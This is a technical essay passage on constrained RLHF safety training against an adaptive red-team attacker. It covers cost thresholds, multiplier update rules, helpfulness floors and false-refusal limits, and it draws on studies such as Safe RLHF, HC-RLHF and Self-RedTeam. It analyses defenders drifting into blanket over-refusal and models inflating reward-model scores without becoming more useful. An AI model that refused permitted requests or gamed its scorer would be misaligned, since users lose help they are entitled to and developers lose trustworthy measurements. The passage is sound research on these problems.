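If the attacker keeps switching tactics, the total change, B, keeps growing with the length of the run. Suppose an attacker moves a tenth of its prompts to new tactics at each of 1,000 updates. Each move adds 0.2 to B, for a total of 200. With the other constants at 1, the bound T^(2/3) × B^(1/3) is 585 out of a possible 1,000. If the attacker instead replaces all its prompts once and then stops changing them, B is 2 and the bound is 126. Both figures leave out changes in the best policy, which would raise them.

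The resets could make this worse. Returning a language model to equal probabilities for every word would destroy it, so in practice a reset would mean going back to an earlier model. Old attacks might then work again, giving the attacker a reason to return to them. Resetting to handle outside change could therefore cause more change, though no one has tested this in attacker–defender training.

Castiglioni and colleagues, like Mannor and colleagues, let the opponent choose each constraint based on the learner's past decisions. But both compare the learner with a fixed policy on the rounds that actually took place. In the game above, always answering looks best on the recorded 200 rounds. If the learner had always answered, though, the opponent would have kept playing hard rounds and the policy would have broken the constraint. High regret against a reacting attacker may therefore reflect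 a benchmark that no defender could have achieved, rather than a fault in the multiplier rule.

Developers control the attacker, so they can limit the variation directly by lowering its learning rate or freezing it for a while. Ding and Lavaei note that if a problem changes only through sudden switches, the variation is at most proportional to the number of switches. The three rounds of *Safe RLHF* had only two, and the multiplier could settle in between. Long freezes may give the multiplier less variation to track, but they may also increase false refusals, as happened with Wen and colleagues' frozen attacker.

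## Where should the cost threshold be set?

The cost threshold b determines how far the mean cost J can rise before the multiplier λ starts to climb. No single value of b suits every stage of training against an attacker, because J depends on the prompts as well as on the defender. Combining a threshold that can move during training with a fixed one for the released model looks more promising than using either alone, though this conclusion rests on calculations and experiments with fixed prompts.

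### What a threshold of zero or −3 allows

A cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe for one response, but a mean cost of zero is a far weaker requirement. If costs follow a bell curve centred on zero, half of all responses are unsafe. At other means, the unsafe share depends on how widely the costs spread:

| Mean cost | Unsafe share, standard deviation 2 | Unsafe share, standard deviation 4 |
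|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −3 | 7% | 23% |
| −6 | 0.1% | 7% |

To bring the unsafe share down to 5 percent, the mean would have to be about −3.3 with the narrower spread and −6.6 with the wider one.

Dai and colleagues set the threshold at 0 in the first round of Safe RLHF and at −3 in the second and third. They describe the threshold as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but they don't explain why they chose −3. One likely reason is that most responses already had costs below 0 after the first round. Keeping the threshold at 0 would then have left the constraint slack from the start of the second round, at least on the old prompts.

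The two thresholds of −3 may not be equally strict, because Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model for each round. In the last two rounds they also added a small penalty on large scores, which tends to pull costs towards zero, so −3 is probably a stricter limit in those rounds than it would have been in the first.

Some cost models have no meaningful zero because they are trained on rankings alone, without safety labels. Two later methods, High-Confidence RLHF (HC-RLHF) and Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), train their cost models this way. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* uses a threshold of −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, because the Llama model had a low mean cost before any safety step. A threshold that works with one cost model is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

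### How the prompt mixture moves the mean

Suppose defender A's responses have a mean cost of −6 on harmless prompts and −2 on attacks. If attacks make up half the prompts, J is −4, which meets a threshold of −3. If attacks make up 80 percent, J is −2.8, which violates it, even though no response has become worse. Defender B has a mean cost of −8 on harmless prompts and +2 on attacks.

| Share of attacks | J for defender A | J for defender B |
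|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5.2 | −6.0 |
| 50% | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| 75% | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| 80% | −2.8 | 0.0 |

Defender B's average response to an attack is unsafe, yet B meets a threshold of −3 if at most half the prompts are attacks. It would meet a threshold of zero even if 80 percent were attacks.

Defender A's violation is only 0.2, but with a step size α of 0.04, the additive rule raises λ by 0.8 every hundred updates until the defender responds. The defender can remove the violation by lowering its cost on attacks by 0.25 points or its cost on harmless prompts by 1 point. Both changes have the same effect on the constraint, but the second may make answers to ordinary questions more cautious.

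If only the share of attacks changes, developers can correct for it, because they choose that share. They could aim for −5 on harmless prompts and −1 on attacks, and weight those targets by the current mixture. The combined threshold would be −3 with 50 percent attacks and −1.8 with 80 percent, and defender A would meet it in both cases. This correction fails when attacks become more effective, because developers do not control how harmful the model's responses to a new attack are.

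### Alternatives to a single mean

Other ways of stating the limit change what can cause a violation:

| Limit on | Can a larger share of attacks cause a violation? | Can more effective attacks cause one? | Can safe answers offset harmful ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean cost over all prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| separate means for attacks and harmless prompts | no | yes, for attacks | only within each group |
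| mean cost on a fixed set of prompts | no | no | yes |
| margin over a reference model | yes, if the margin is smaller on attacks | yes, if the reference model resists them better | yes |
| mean of the positive costs | yes | yes | no |
| share of harmful responses | yes | yes, if more responses cross zero | no |

Separate limits for attacks and other prompts, each with its own multiplier, would reveal that defender B's responses to attacks average +2, however cautious its other answers are. Han's training similarly applied a harm limit only to prompts labelled harmful. With separate limits, only the attack multiplier rises when attacks become more effective. A defender that recognises the attacks then has no direct incentive to change its other answers, but one that cannot tell attacks from other prompts will still refuse both.

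Developers could also calculate the violation on a fixed set of saved prompts while continuing to train the defender on the attacker's current prompts. A rise in J would then mean the defender had become worse. However, λ would not respond to any attack the attacker discovered later. Developers could periodically add new attacks to the saved set, but they would have to keep the saved prompts out of training, or the defender might learn those prompts without becoming safer on others.

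*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the trained model to beat a reference model's mean safety score by a chosen margin on the same prompts. Any amount that the scorer adds to every response to a prompt cancels out, so the margin is meaningful even if the scorer's zero point is arbitrary. Huang and colleagues point out that a margin is mathematically equivalent to an ordinary threshold when the prompts are fixed. The two differ when the prompts change. If a new style of attack raises both models' costs by 3 points, J rises by 3 but the difference between the models stays the same.

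An attacker trained against the defender would weaken this protection by finding prompts on which the defender fails and the reference model does not. A margin also does not limit total harm, since a defender with a mean cost of 5 would satisfy a required margin of 3 if the reference model's mean cost were 8.

Peng and colleagues count every negative cost as zero before taking the mean. For their pair of responses with costs of −10 and 5, this "rectified" mean is 2.5 instead of −2.5. Their algorithm trains on reward alone for safe responses, and on the usual combination of reward and cost, divided by 1 + λ, for unsafe ones. The number of unsafe responses fell when they applied this algorithm to the model that training on the ordinary mean had not made safer.

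Rectifying the costs also changes when refusal is the better choice. In an earlier example, a harmless answer had a cost of −2 and a refusal −3, so refusing became better once λ exceeded 4. Rectification sets both costs to zero, so no value of λ makes refusing better.

With a limit of zero, this approach leaves no slack, because the mean of the positive costs can never be negative. A plain gradient update could therefore raise λ after a successful attack but never lower it. Most of the theoretical guarantees also require that some policy can meet the constraint with room to spare, and no policy could. A small positive limit, such as 0.1, would address both problems.

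A limit on the share of responses with a cost above zero would also stop safe answers from offsetting harmful ones, and it would make λ less sensitive to the severity of attacks. In the earlier example with indistinguishable prompts, the harm of each bad answer tripled but the share of harmful answers stayed the same, so λ would not have changed under this limit. But λ would also fail to respond if an attack turned mildly harmful answers into very dangerous ones.

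Errors in the cost model can make a limit on the rate of harmful answers much harder to meet. Suppose a cost model misjudged 15 percent of safe answers and 15 percent of harmful ones, roughly the overall error rate of the later cost models in *Safe RLHF*. If 2 percent of a defender's answers were harmful, the cost model would label about 16 percent as harmful. The defender could then meet a limit of 5 percent only by switching to answers that the cost model classifies more reliably. Refusals may be the easiest of these to learn.

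### A margin for statistical uncertainty

Even with fixed prompts, a sample of responses gives only an estimate of J. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, allows for this uncertainty in two stages. Developers set aside some prompts for a final test and train on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

estimated J + K × (standard deviation of costs) ≤ b

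K grows with the required confidence and shrinks with the number of samples. After training, the safety test uses the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on mean cost. The procedure returns the model only if this bound is no higher than the threshold. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and developers can keep using the original model. If the sample mean follows a normal distribution, the chance of returning a model whose true mean cost exceeds the threshold is at most δ, which was 10 percent in the experiments.

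The target for mean cost in training is much lower than the test requires. With 128 responses per batch and 4,000 in the test, the formula for K gives about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 4, the training target is about 2 points below the threshold, but a model passes the test with a sample mean only about 0.08 below it. The larger margin in training allows for the many comparisons made on the same data, which can make a model look safer than it is.

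In attacker–defender training, including the standard deviation of costs in the constraint would mean that new prompts could also raise λ by making costs more variable. If an attacker's prompts increased the standard deviation from 4 to 6 without changing the mean, the left-hand side of the constraint would rise by about 1 point.

To check the guarantee, the study ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 1,000 training samples and a threshold of zero. Every model passed the test, and none exceeded the threshold on a large held-out set. Thirty runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent. A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B:

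| Threshold | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF met it | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| HC-RLHF met it | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

These are single runs, and the comparison shows only whether each model met its threshold, not how helpful it remained. In a separate test on 100 prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29. The pessimistic constraint therefore did not reduce helpfulness in this test. However, HC-RLHF also replaced PPO with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

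The guarantee assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the reserved ones, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* acknowledges that adapting adversaries can break this assumption. For example, Defender A has a mean cost of −4 on 4,000 prompts, half of them attacks. Its upper bound is about −3.9, so it easily passes a threshold of −3. When 80 percent of the prompts are attacks, its mean cost rises to −2.8, which is above the threshold. A larger test set would move the bound closer to −4, but it would still not apply to the mixture with more attacks.

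Testing on the latest attacks would cover those attacks but not whatever the attacker learns next. The 10 percent limit also no longer holds if developers test successive versions of the defender on the same prompts until one passes, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

### How fast the multiplier grows as the threshold tightens

LARA shows how much a small change in the threshold can matter. It leaves the language model unchanged, samples 20 responses to each prompt and picks the one with the highest r − λc. Beforehand, it calculates the λ that a given threshold needs from 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* reports these values for Llama-3.2-3B:

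| Threshold | λ needed | Resulting mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no value works | |

Tightening the threshold from −4 to −4.25 nearly triples λ, and tightening it by another 0.25 multiplies λ by about ten. Because λ is the rate at which reward (after the drift penalty) falls as the threshold tightens, we can use it to estimate the loss from each step. The step from −4 to −4.25 lowers reward by between 0.15 and 0.42 points, and the step from −4.25 to −4.5 lowers it by between 0.42 and 4.3.

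An attack that raised the cost of every response by 0.25 points would have the same effect as tightening the threshold by 0.25. With b at −4.25, λ would have to rise from 1.7 to 17. With b at −4, an attack that raised costs by a full point would make the constraint impossible to meet. These effects are inferred, since LARA's prompts were fixed and a defender in training can learn responses with lower costs than any of the 20 samples.

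Developers should set the threshold some margin above the lowest mean cost that the defender can reach on current attacks, which will often be the cost of refusing. If refusals have a cost of −3 and every other response has a higher cost, a threshold of −3 makes blanket refusal the only way to meet the constraint.

The study also measured the effect of setting λ higher than the threshold requires. At a threshold of −4, it compared the calculated λ of about 0.6 with a λ of 2, using independent reward and cost models to score responses to 1,024 prompts. The higher λ reduced helpfulness and made the responses only marginally less harmful. The gain was probably small because a λ of 2 corresponds in the table to a threshold just below −4.25, which lowers mean cost by only about a quarter of a point.

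GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness hardly changed with λ. According to the study, this is because the judge merges the two qualities, since its ratings of them correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. Alternatively, the responses may differ too little to notice, because they all come from the same unchanged model.

### Should the threshold follow the attacker?

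If the threshold stays fixed as attacks improve, the permitted harm stays constant and the answer rate falls. In the example with indistinguishable prompts, tripling the harm of a bad answer cut the permitted answer rate from 50 to 17 percent. If the threshold rose with the attack, from 0.15 to 0.45, the defender could still answer half the prompts but would cause three times as much harm.

A threshold b that rises as attacks improve can become much looser without any increase in the multiplier λ. If better attacks raise J by 0.5 points per round and b rises by the same amount, a limit of −3 becomes 0 after six rounds and +3 after twelve. λ doesn't rise because the violation never becomes positive.

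One compromise is to let training loosen the threshold from b to b + u, but subtract a penalty of κu²/2 from the objective, where κ is a constant that developers choose. At the optimum, the marginal penalty, κu, equals the marginal benefit, λ, so the threshold loosens by λ/κ. The table applies this to the example after the harm has tripled, with κ = 10.

| Threshold | Mean harm | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|
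| fixed | 0.15 | 17% |
| loosens at a price | 0.25 | 28% |
| follows the attack fully | 0.45 | 50% |

Developers could also loosen the threshold temporarily. Suppose b is −3 and new attacks raise the current defender's mean cost from −4 to −1. Developers run the same defender on the old and new prompts, measure the 3-point increase, and raise b by the same amount to 0, which removes the violation. They then lower b by 0.01 per update, returning it to −3 after 300 updates. This gives the defender time to learn the new attacks before λ rises. But if the attacker changed tactics often and developers restarted the schedule each time, the threshold would still drift upwards.

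This kind of schedule is untested, and it would be risky in a system that serves users while it learns. In safety training, the limit on the released model matters more than the limits used during training, and it can stay fixed. Developers could save attacks from every stage of training and use a held-out test like HC-RLHF's to check the final defender against the original threshold of −3. A defender that still cannot distinguish disguised attacks from harmless prompts might pass only by refusing many of both, regardless of the schedule for b.

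## Should the constraint be on harm, on helpfulness or on refusals?

A defender can meet a strict harm limit by refusing, so developers might instead require a minimum average helpfulness and reduce harm as far as that allows. On fixed prompts, the two approaches can lead to the same model. Against an attacker that keeps improving, a harm limit makes the defender less helpful, while a helpfulness minimum lets harm rise.

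### Four ways to state the problem

R is the mean reward (the average helpfulness score), and F is the false refusal rate (the share of harmless prompts that the defender declines).

| Design | Objective | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Harm limit | maximise R | J ≤ b |
| Helpfulness floor | minimise J | R ≥ f |
| False-refusal limit | minimise J | F ≤ q |
| Several limits | maximise R, or stay close to the starting model | two or more of the above |

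Each constraint has its own multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives the general form, in which some goals have weights that developers choose in advance and others have learned multipliers. The model then trains on the weighted sum. Under a helpfulness floor, for example, the defender trains on μr − c, where μ is the floor's multiplier. The additive rule raises μ when helpfulness is too low:

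μ ← max(0, μ + α(f − R))

Harm limits are standard in constrained RLHF. False-refusal limits are more recent, and both Han and the 2026 study of steering vectors combine them with harm limits. Examples of RLHF that minimises a learned harm cost subject to a helpfulness floor are hard to find, so the evidence on floors comes from related problems.

A false-refusal limit is weaker than a helpfulness floor in one respect, because a vague or useless answer does not count as a refusal. In the Self-RedTeam runs without added examples of ordinary answers, refusal rates changed by only a few points while answer quality fell sharply.

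### One curve on fixed prompts

Every policy has some level of helpfulness R and some level of harm J. If we choose at random between two policies, we get the average of their values, so the achievable pairs form a convex region. The best policies lie along the part of its edge where more helpfulness always comes with more harm. A harm limit selects the point on this edge where J = b, and a helpfulness floor selects the point where R = f.

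In the earlier example, 30 percent of prompts are harmful, and the defender cannot tell them apart from the rest and answers a share p of all prompts. Helpfulness is 0.7p and harm is 0.3p. A harm limit of 0.15 allows p up to 0.5, which gives helpfulness of at most 0.35. If developers instead require helpfulness of at least 0.35, the least harmful policy again has p = 0.5 and harm of 0.15.

A harm limit trains the defender on r − λc, and a helpfulness floor trains it on μr − c. These scores rank responses identically when μ = 1/λ, so a λ of 2.33 corresponds to a μ of 0.43.

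Under a harm limit, the drift penalty is usually subtracted from the reward, so the two designs trace the same curve only if the helpfulness floor also applies to reward after the penalty. If developers put the floor on reward alone and add a separate drift penalty to the harm cost, the two designs match only when the new penalty's strength equals the original's divided by λ.

Du and colleagues found that as they loosened the cost threshold, helpfulness scores rose and harmlessness scores fell on a fixed test set. They did not run the reverse experiment, with a floor on helpfulness. The equivalence between the two constraints applies to ideal policies, which a real training run may not reach.

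The form of the constraint did affect results when Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, compared several on the same data. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human's, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. Pushing either score past a certain point made the text worse on other measures of quality, so they used those points as thresholds:

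- **Floors:** stay close to the starting model while keeping each score at or above its threshold.
- **Exact targets:** stay close to the starting model while holding each score at its threshold.
- **Ceilings:** maximise a weighted sum of the scores while keeping each at or below its threshold.

Floors and exact targets produced the best text, with exact targets slightly ahead by the end. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the weaker results with ceilings to unstable training. But the ceiling version also had a different objective, so the direction of the constraint may not be the reason. None of the versions limited harm or refusals.

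Their results also suggest that setting a helpfulness floor too high is risky. When they raised the exact targets by 10 percent, the model kept increasing its scores past the point where higher scores meant better text. A defender under a demanding floor could likewise learn to score higher on the reward model without becoming more useful. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a learned reward model, still to prevent overoptimisation rather than to balance helpfulness against harm.

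### What gives way when the attack improves

If the attacker triples the harm from each harmful answer, so that harm is 0.9p, the edge of the achievable region moves and the designs no longer give the same result.

| Design | Answer rate | Helpfulness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, before the attack improves | 50% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Harm limit of 0.15 | 17% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Helpfulness floor of 0.35 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
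| False-refusal limit of 50% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The helpfulness floor and the false-refusal limit have the same effect here, but they differ if the attacker's prompts make up a larger share of training. If the harmful share rises from 30 to 50 percent and harm per answer stays the same, harmless prompts can contribute at most 0.5 to helpfulness. The defender must then answer 70 percent of all prompts to keep R at 0.35, and harm rises to 0.35. Under the false-refusal limit, the defender still answers half of all prompts, and harm is 0.25. If the harmful share reached 70 percent, no policy could meet the floor.

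Developers can avoid this by averaging helpfulness over harmless prompts only. This also prevents a defender from meeting the helpfulness floor partly by complying with attacks. That could happen with an average over all prompts, because a reward model trained on helpfulness alone may give a high score to a complete answer to a harmful request.

The multiplier also behaves differently under a helpfulness floor. With a harm limit, the improved attack raises λ immediately, even though the example now needs a lower λ. With a floor, the attack does not change helpfulness at first, so μ stays the same. The defender then responds to the higher costs by refusing more, which pushes helpfulness below 0.35 and raises μ. μ should rise, because meeting the floor at the new costs requires a μ of 1.29 instead of 0.43.

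A delay can still make the defender overshoot, but towards harm instead of refusal. Suppose the defender answers only 0.1 percent of prompts, as in the earlier calculation, and α is 0.5. Each update then adds about 0.17 to μ. If the defender takes nine updates to start answering again, μ reaches 2. With the drift penalty rescaled to match the earlier example, a defender that fully adapted to this value would answer 99.7 percent of prompts and cause harm of 0.90, six times the original level. No attacker–defender run has tested for this overshoot either.

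### A floor on accuracy in image classification

Constrained training against an adapting attacker has been done for image classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise images that an attacker had subtly altered. Every training step included a search for new alterations that fooled the current network. Training minimised the error on altered images, subject to a limit on the error on the original ones. This limit works like a helpfulness floor, since it protects ordinary performance while training reduces the damage from attacks.

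The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as the percentage of test images classified correctly. A higher limit allows more error on the original images.

| Training method | Original images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 94.0 | 0.01 |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| Learned multiplier, limit 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
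| Learned multiplier, limit 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| Learned multiplier, limit 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Fixed weight of 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

The limit controlled the trade-off as intended. In the run that Robey and colleagues plot, the multiplier rose while the network was violating the limit and began to fall once the network met it. The advantage over a well-chosen fixed weight looks small, because the fixed weight of 0.1 did better on both measures than the learned multiplier with a limit of 0.5. Robey and colleagues nonetheless argue that the strong results depend on the learned multiplier.

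Where the constraint is measured matters more for language models. The attacker alters images, but the constraint applies only to the originals, which the attacker cannot change. The violation can therefore change only when the network changes, so cost shift cannot affect the multiplier. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same formulation.

Robey and colleagues also prove that the best multiplier is at most the worst-case error of a network that fits the original images perfectly, divided by the limit. A stronger attack or a stricter limit raises this bound. They treat the multiplier's size as a measure of how hard it is to make the network robust without losing ordinary accuracy. Developers who used a helpfulness floor could watch μ for the same reason, since a persistent rise would suggest that attacks had become harder to resist without losing helpfulness.

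### When two limits conflict

A harm limit combined with a helpfulness floor is meant to rule out both blanket refusal and a failing defence, but the two constraints can become incompatible when the attack improves. In the worked example, a harm limit of 0.15 and a floor of 0.35 can both be met before the attack improves, but only at p = 0.5. Once harmful answers do three times as much harm, the harm limit requires p to be at most 0.17, while the floor still requires at least 0.5. No policy satisfies both, so the multipliers have no values to converge to.

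The multiplier on harm, λ, pushes the answer rate p down, and the multiplier on helpfulness, μ, pushes it up. If both follow the additive rule with the same step size and the defender keeps up with them, they balance at an answer rate of about 29 percent, where helpfulness is 0.20 and harm is 0.26. Both constraints are still broken, helpfulness by 0.15 and harm by 0.11, so both multipliers keep rising. With α at 0.5, λ gains about 57 and μ about 73 every thousand updates.

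The answer rate stays steady during this climb only because two growing forces nearly cancel. With λ at 57 and the earlier temperature of 0.2, a further 1 percent rise in the cost of a harmful answer would cut the answer rate from 29 percent to about 3 percent until the multipliers adjusted.

Developers can leave a margin between the two limits to allow for better attacks. In this example, both limits can hold as long as the floor is no higher than 0.35/h, where h is the harm assigned to a harmful answer. A floor of 0.2 is therefore compatible with the harm limit until h exceeds 1.75. A strong enough attacker will still use up the margin if the defender cannot learn to tell the prompts apart.

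Measurement errors can create a conflict where none exists. Han shows that if a scorer overstates a rate by some bias, a multiplier that settles holds the true rate at the limit minus the bias. With the scorer that overstated refusals by 16 points, Han's limit of 10 percent amounted to demanding a true refusal rate of −6 percent. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and weakened the limit on harm:

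| Limits used in training | Harmful replies to test attacks |
|---|---|
| Neither | 13.1% |
| Harm and refusals, uncorrected scores | 11.9% |
| Harm only, uncorrected scores | 9.1% |
| Harm and refusals, corrected scores | 6.1% |

These are averages over three runs. An incorrect limit on refusals was worse for safety than no limit on them. The correction used a few hundred training responses that a separate judge had labelled, and it reduced both biases to about 1 point. An attacker could make such a correction out of date by changing the style of the prompts. The bias on refusals stayed between 14 and 18 points throughout Han's run, but the bias on harm changed as the model learned, even with fixed prompts.

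After Han corrected the scores, the multiplier on refusals stayed at or near zero. The low rate of false refusals, at most 2 percent on 400 harmless test questions, therefore came from rewards for answering harmless prompts, not from the limit on refusals. *CARGO-VL* (2026) provides better evidence that such a limit can help. It trains models, without a trained attacker, to decide when to answer a question about an image and when to decline. Freezing its multipliers brought back either one-sided answers or too much declining.

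### Self-RedTeam as a constrained game

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe Self-RedTeam as a two-player game in which each player must choose from a restricted set of policies. Both must use the prescribed format. The attacker must also remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender "must not refuse benign queries". Within these sets, the safety reward is zero-sum.

No one can enforce such restrictions exactly on a neural network, so Liu and colleagues replace them with a penalty equal to λ times the amount by which a player violates them. This λ is a fixed weight, not a learned multiplier. In theory, the penalised game approaches the restricted one as λ grows.

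Self-RedTeam's implementation, by contrast, penalizes only format errors and the attacker's failure to preserve the intent of each request. The reward for refusing correctly is part of the game between attacker and defender, so there is no limit on false refusals. The defender can refuse more often in exchange for less harm, at a rate set by the fixed rewards.

The restriction also creates a gap in the safety proof. Liu and colleagues prove that every response is safe at equilibrium by supposing that some prompt draws an unsafe one. The attacker could then use that prompt every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything, so the players would not be at equilibrium. But in the restricted game the defender can't refuse everything, because it isn't allowed to refuse harmless queries.

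Liu and colleagues say that the theorem applies unchanged. It would hold if some permitted defender refused every harmful prompt and safely answered every harmless one. In theory, such a defender exists whenever the text of a prompt determines whether it is harmful, but a real network may be unable to learn the distinction. In the worked example, where the prompts look identical, a defender forbidden to refuse any harmless prompt would have to answer every prompt.

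### Severe harms and useful products

A harm limit is easiest to justify when the possible harm is severe. If an attacker finds a better way to obtain instructions for a biological weapon, few developers would keep the answer rate constant and accept more successful attacks. Under a harm limit, the model becomes less helpful instead. Developers can also check the limit directly before release, using a formal held-out test like the one in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

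A limit on average harm is a poor fit for rare disasters because many safe answers can offset a disastrous one. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead requires every training example to meet its own constraint while the model stays close to a helpful but unsafe model. The method uses supervised training on fixed examples. An attacker that kept writing new prompts would keep adding constraints, and each new constraint would have no earlier violations from which to set its multiplier.

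A helpfulness floor makes more sense when the worst likely harm is mild and refusal defeats the purpose of the product. For example, a cooking assistant that refuses most questions about knives is useless, which is worse than an occasional rude answer. The floor also stops training against a strong attacker from pushing the model towards blanket refusal.

A floor on helpfulness can hide a failing defence. In the worked example, harm triples while helpfulness stays at exactly 0.35, and the constraint holds throughout. Developers who checked only whether training had met its constraint would see no problem. They would need a separate harm test whose result could stop a release.

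Harm figures alone can be misleading in the same way. Han found that instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harmful replies to 5.0 percent, about the same as the best trained version. But the instructed model refused 25 percent of harmless test questions that look risky, compared with 4 percent for the trained one.

A sensible compromise would put a strict limit on severe harms only, require a minimum level of helpfulness on harmless prompts, and minimise milder harms within those bounds. The two constraints would conflict less often than if the limit covered all harms, because requests for severe harm make up a small part of what most products handle. They would still conflict if an attacker could make such requests indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

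### Deceptive harmless prompts

An attacker can shift measured helpfulness and refusals as well as harm. In Self-RedTeam, half of the harmless prompts are the attacker's rewrites. Suppose a defender refuses 2 percent of the plain requests and 20 percent of the rewritten ones, so its false refusal rate is 11 percent. If the attacker's rewrites become more deceptive and the defender refuses 40 percent of them, the rate rises to 21 percent and exceeds a limit of 15 percent, even though the defender has not changed.

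The attacker has many opportunities to do this. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that safety training left models refusing more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that look toxic. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* found that models were more likely to refuse harmless prompts that were closer in meaning to the cues they had learned to associate with refusal. This held for different degrees of rephrasing.

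The refusal multiplier then rises, which pushes the defender to answer more of the prompts that look suspicious, including real attacks. If the attacker also improves its harmful prompts, both multipliers rise and the defender faces the conflict described above. Self-RedTeam's attacker earns rewards for both kinds of success, so two learned multipliers added to that system would probably be exposed to both kinds of shift.

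Mislabelled prompts make the problem worse. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the share of rewrites that preserved the original intent fell to about 60 percent. If 10 percent of requests labelled harmless had become harmful and training kept the labels, a perfect defender would appear to have a false refusal rate of 10 percent. It could meet a limit of 5 percent only by answering some harmful requests. Self-RedTeam avoids this error by classifying each prompt after the rewrite, though its classifier can also make mistakes.

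Following Robey and colleagues, developers could keep this shift from affecting the multiplier by measuring refusals only on a set of harmless prompts that the attacker cannot alter. The set would need to include prompts that resemble attacks as well as plain questions, and it could cover only the styles of attack that developers already know.

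## Which update rules damp the swings?

Adding a term for the current violation to the ordinary sum of past violations damps the swings in λ on many fixed tasks. The evidence comes mostly from simulated robots. But against an attacker, the extra term raises λ most just after a cost shift, when λ should fall in the earlier worked example. Rules that also correct for the scale of the costs look better suited to training against an attacker, but no attacker–defender experiment has tested them.

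### Why the ordinary rule overshoots

Under the additive rule, λ peaks just as mean cost J gets back to the threshold b, and it falls only while J is below b. For example, a violation of 1 that lasts ten updates at α = 0.1 adds 1 to λ. If J then settles 0.2 below b, each update removes only 0.02, and λ takes fifty updates to return to its old value. This can happen even if the prompts never change.

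Engineers call a rule that sums past errors integral control. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained a simulated four-legged robot with the ordinary rule. Cost and λ rose and fell throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

A simplified model, invented for illustration, reproduces the cycle. Let λ* be the multiplier that the constraint needs, and suppose each update of the defender changes the violation g as follows:

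new g = 0.9g − (λ − λ*)

At the right multiplier, λ*, the violation g shrinks by 10 percent per update, and each unit of excess λ lowers it by another point per update. If λ starts at λ* and new prompts raise g from 0 to 3, the ordinary rule with α = 0.04 takes seven updates to bring J below the threshold. By then λ is 0.44 too high, so J keeps falling until it is 1.6 points below the threshold.

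### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues replaced the ordinary rule with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, a standard tool in engineering. Each update has three steps:

1. Measure the violation g and the rise in mean cost since the last update, d. If the cost has fallen, d is zero.
2. Add g to a running sum I, and reset I to zero if it becomes negative.
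3. Set λ = max(0, K_P g + K_I I + K_D d).

Developers choose the three constants, called gains. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the additive rule with K_I as the step size.

If K_I is 0.04 and the other two gains are 0.3 in the simplified model, the integral term adds 0.12 to λ on the first update after the 3-point shift, and the proportional and derivative terms add 0.9 each. The derivative term disappears at the next update because J has stopped rising. The proportional term shrinks with the violation and turns negative once J falls below b, which lowers λ while the integral term's sum is still close to its peak. Without the integral term, λ would be zero whenever J equals b, so the constraint could not hold exactly on any problem that needs a positive multiplier.

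| Terms used | Peak of λ above λ* | Updates until J is below b | Furthest J falls below b | Updates until g stays within 5% of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| integral only | 0.44 | 7 | 1.6 | 50 |
| proportional and integral | 1.02 | 4 | 0.44 | 20 |
| all three | 1.92 | 4 | 0.32 | 17 |

The extra terms make λ peak higher but for a much shorter time.

If we treat the updates as continuous, the model becomes the equation for a weight on a spring, where g′ and g″ are the first and second rates of change of g:

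g″ + (0.1 + K_P)g′ + K_I g = 0

The middle term damps the swings. The violation swings back and forth when 0.1 + K_P is less than 2√K_I. Here 2√K_I is 0.4, so K_P = 0.3 is just enough to stop the swings. Stooke and colleagues derive a general version of this result and show that the proportional term adds damping without moving the solution. They warn that the derivative term, which responds to the trend, may be prone to instability.

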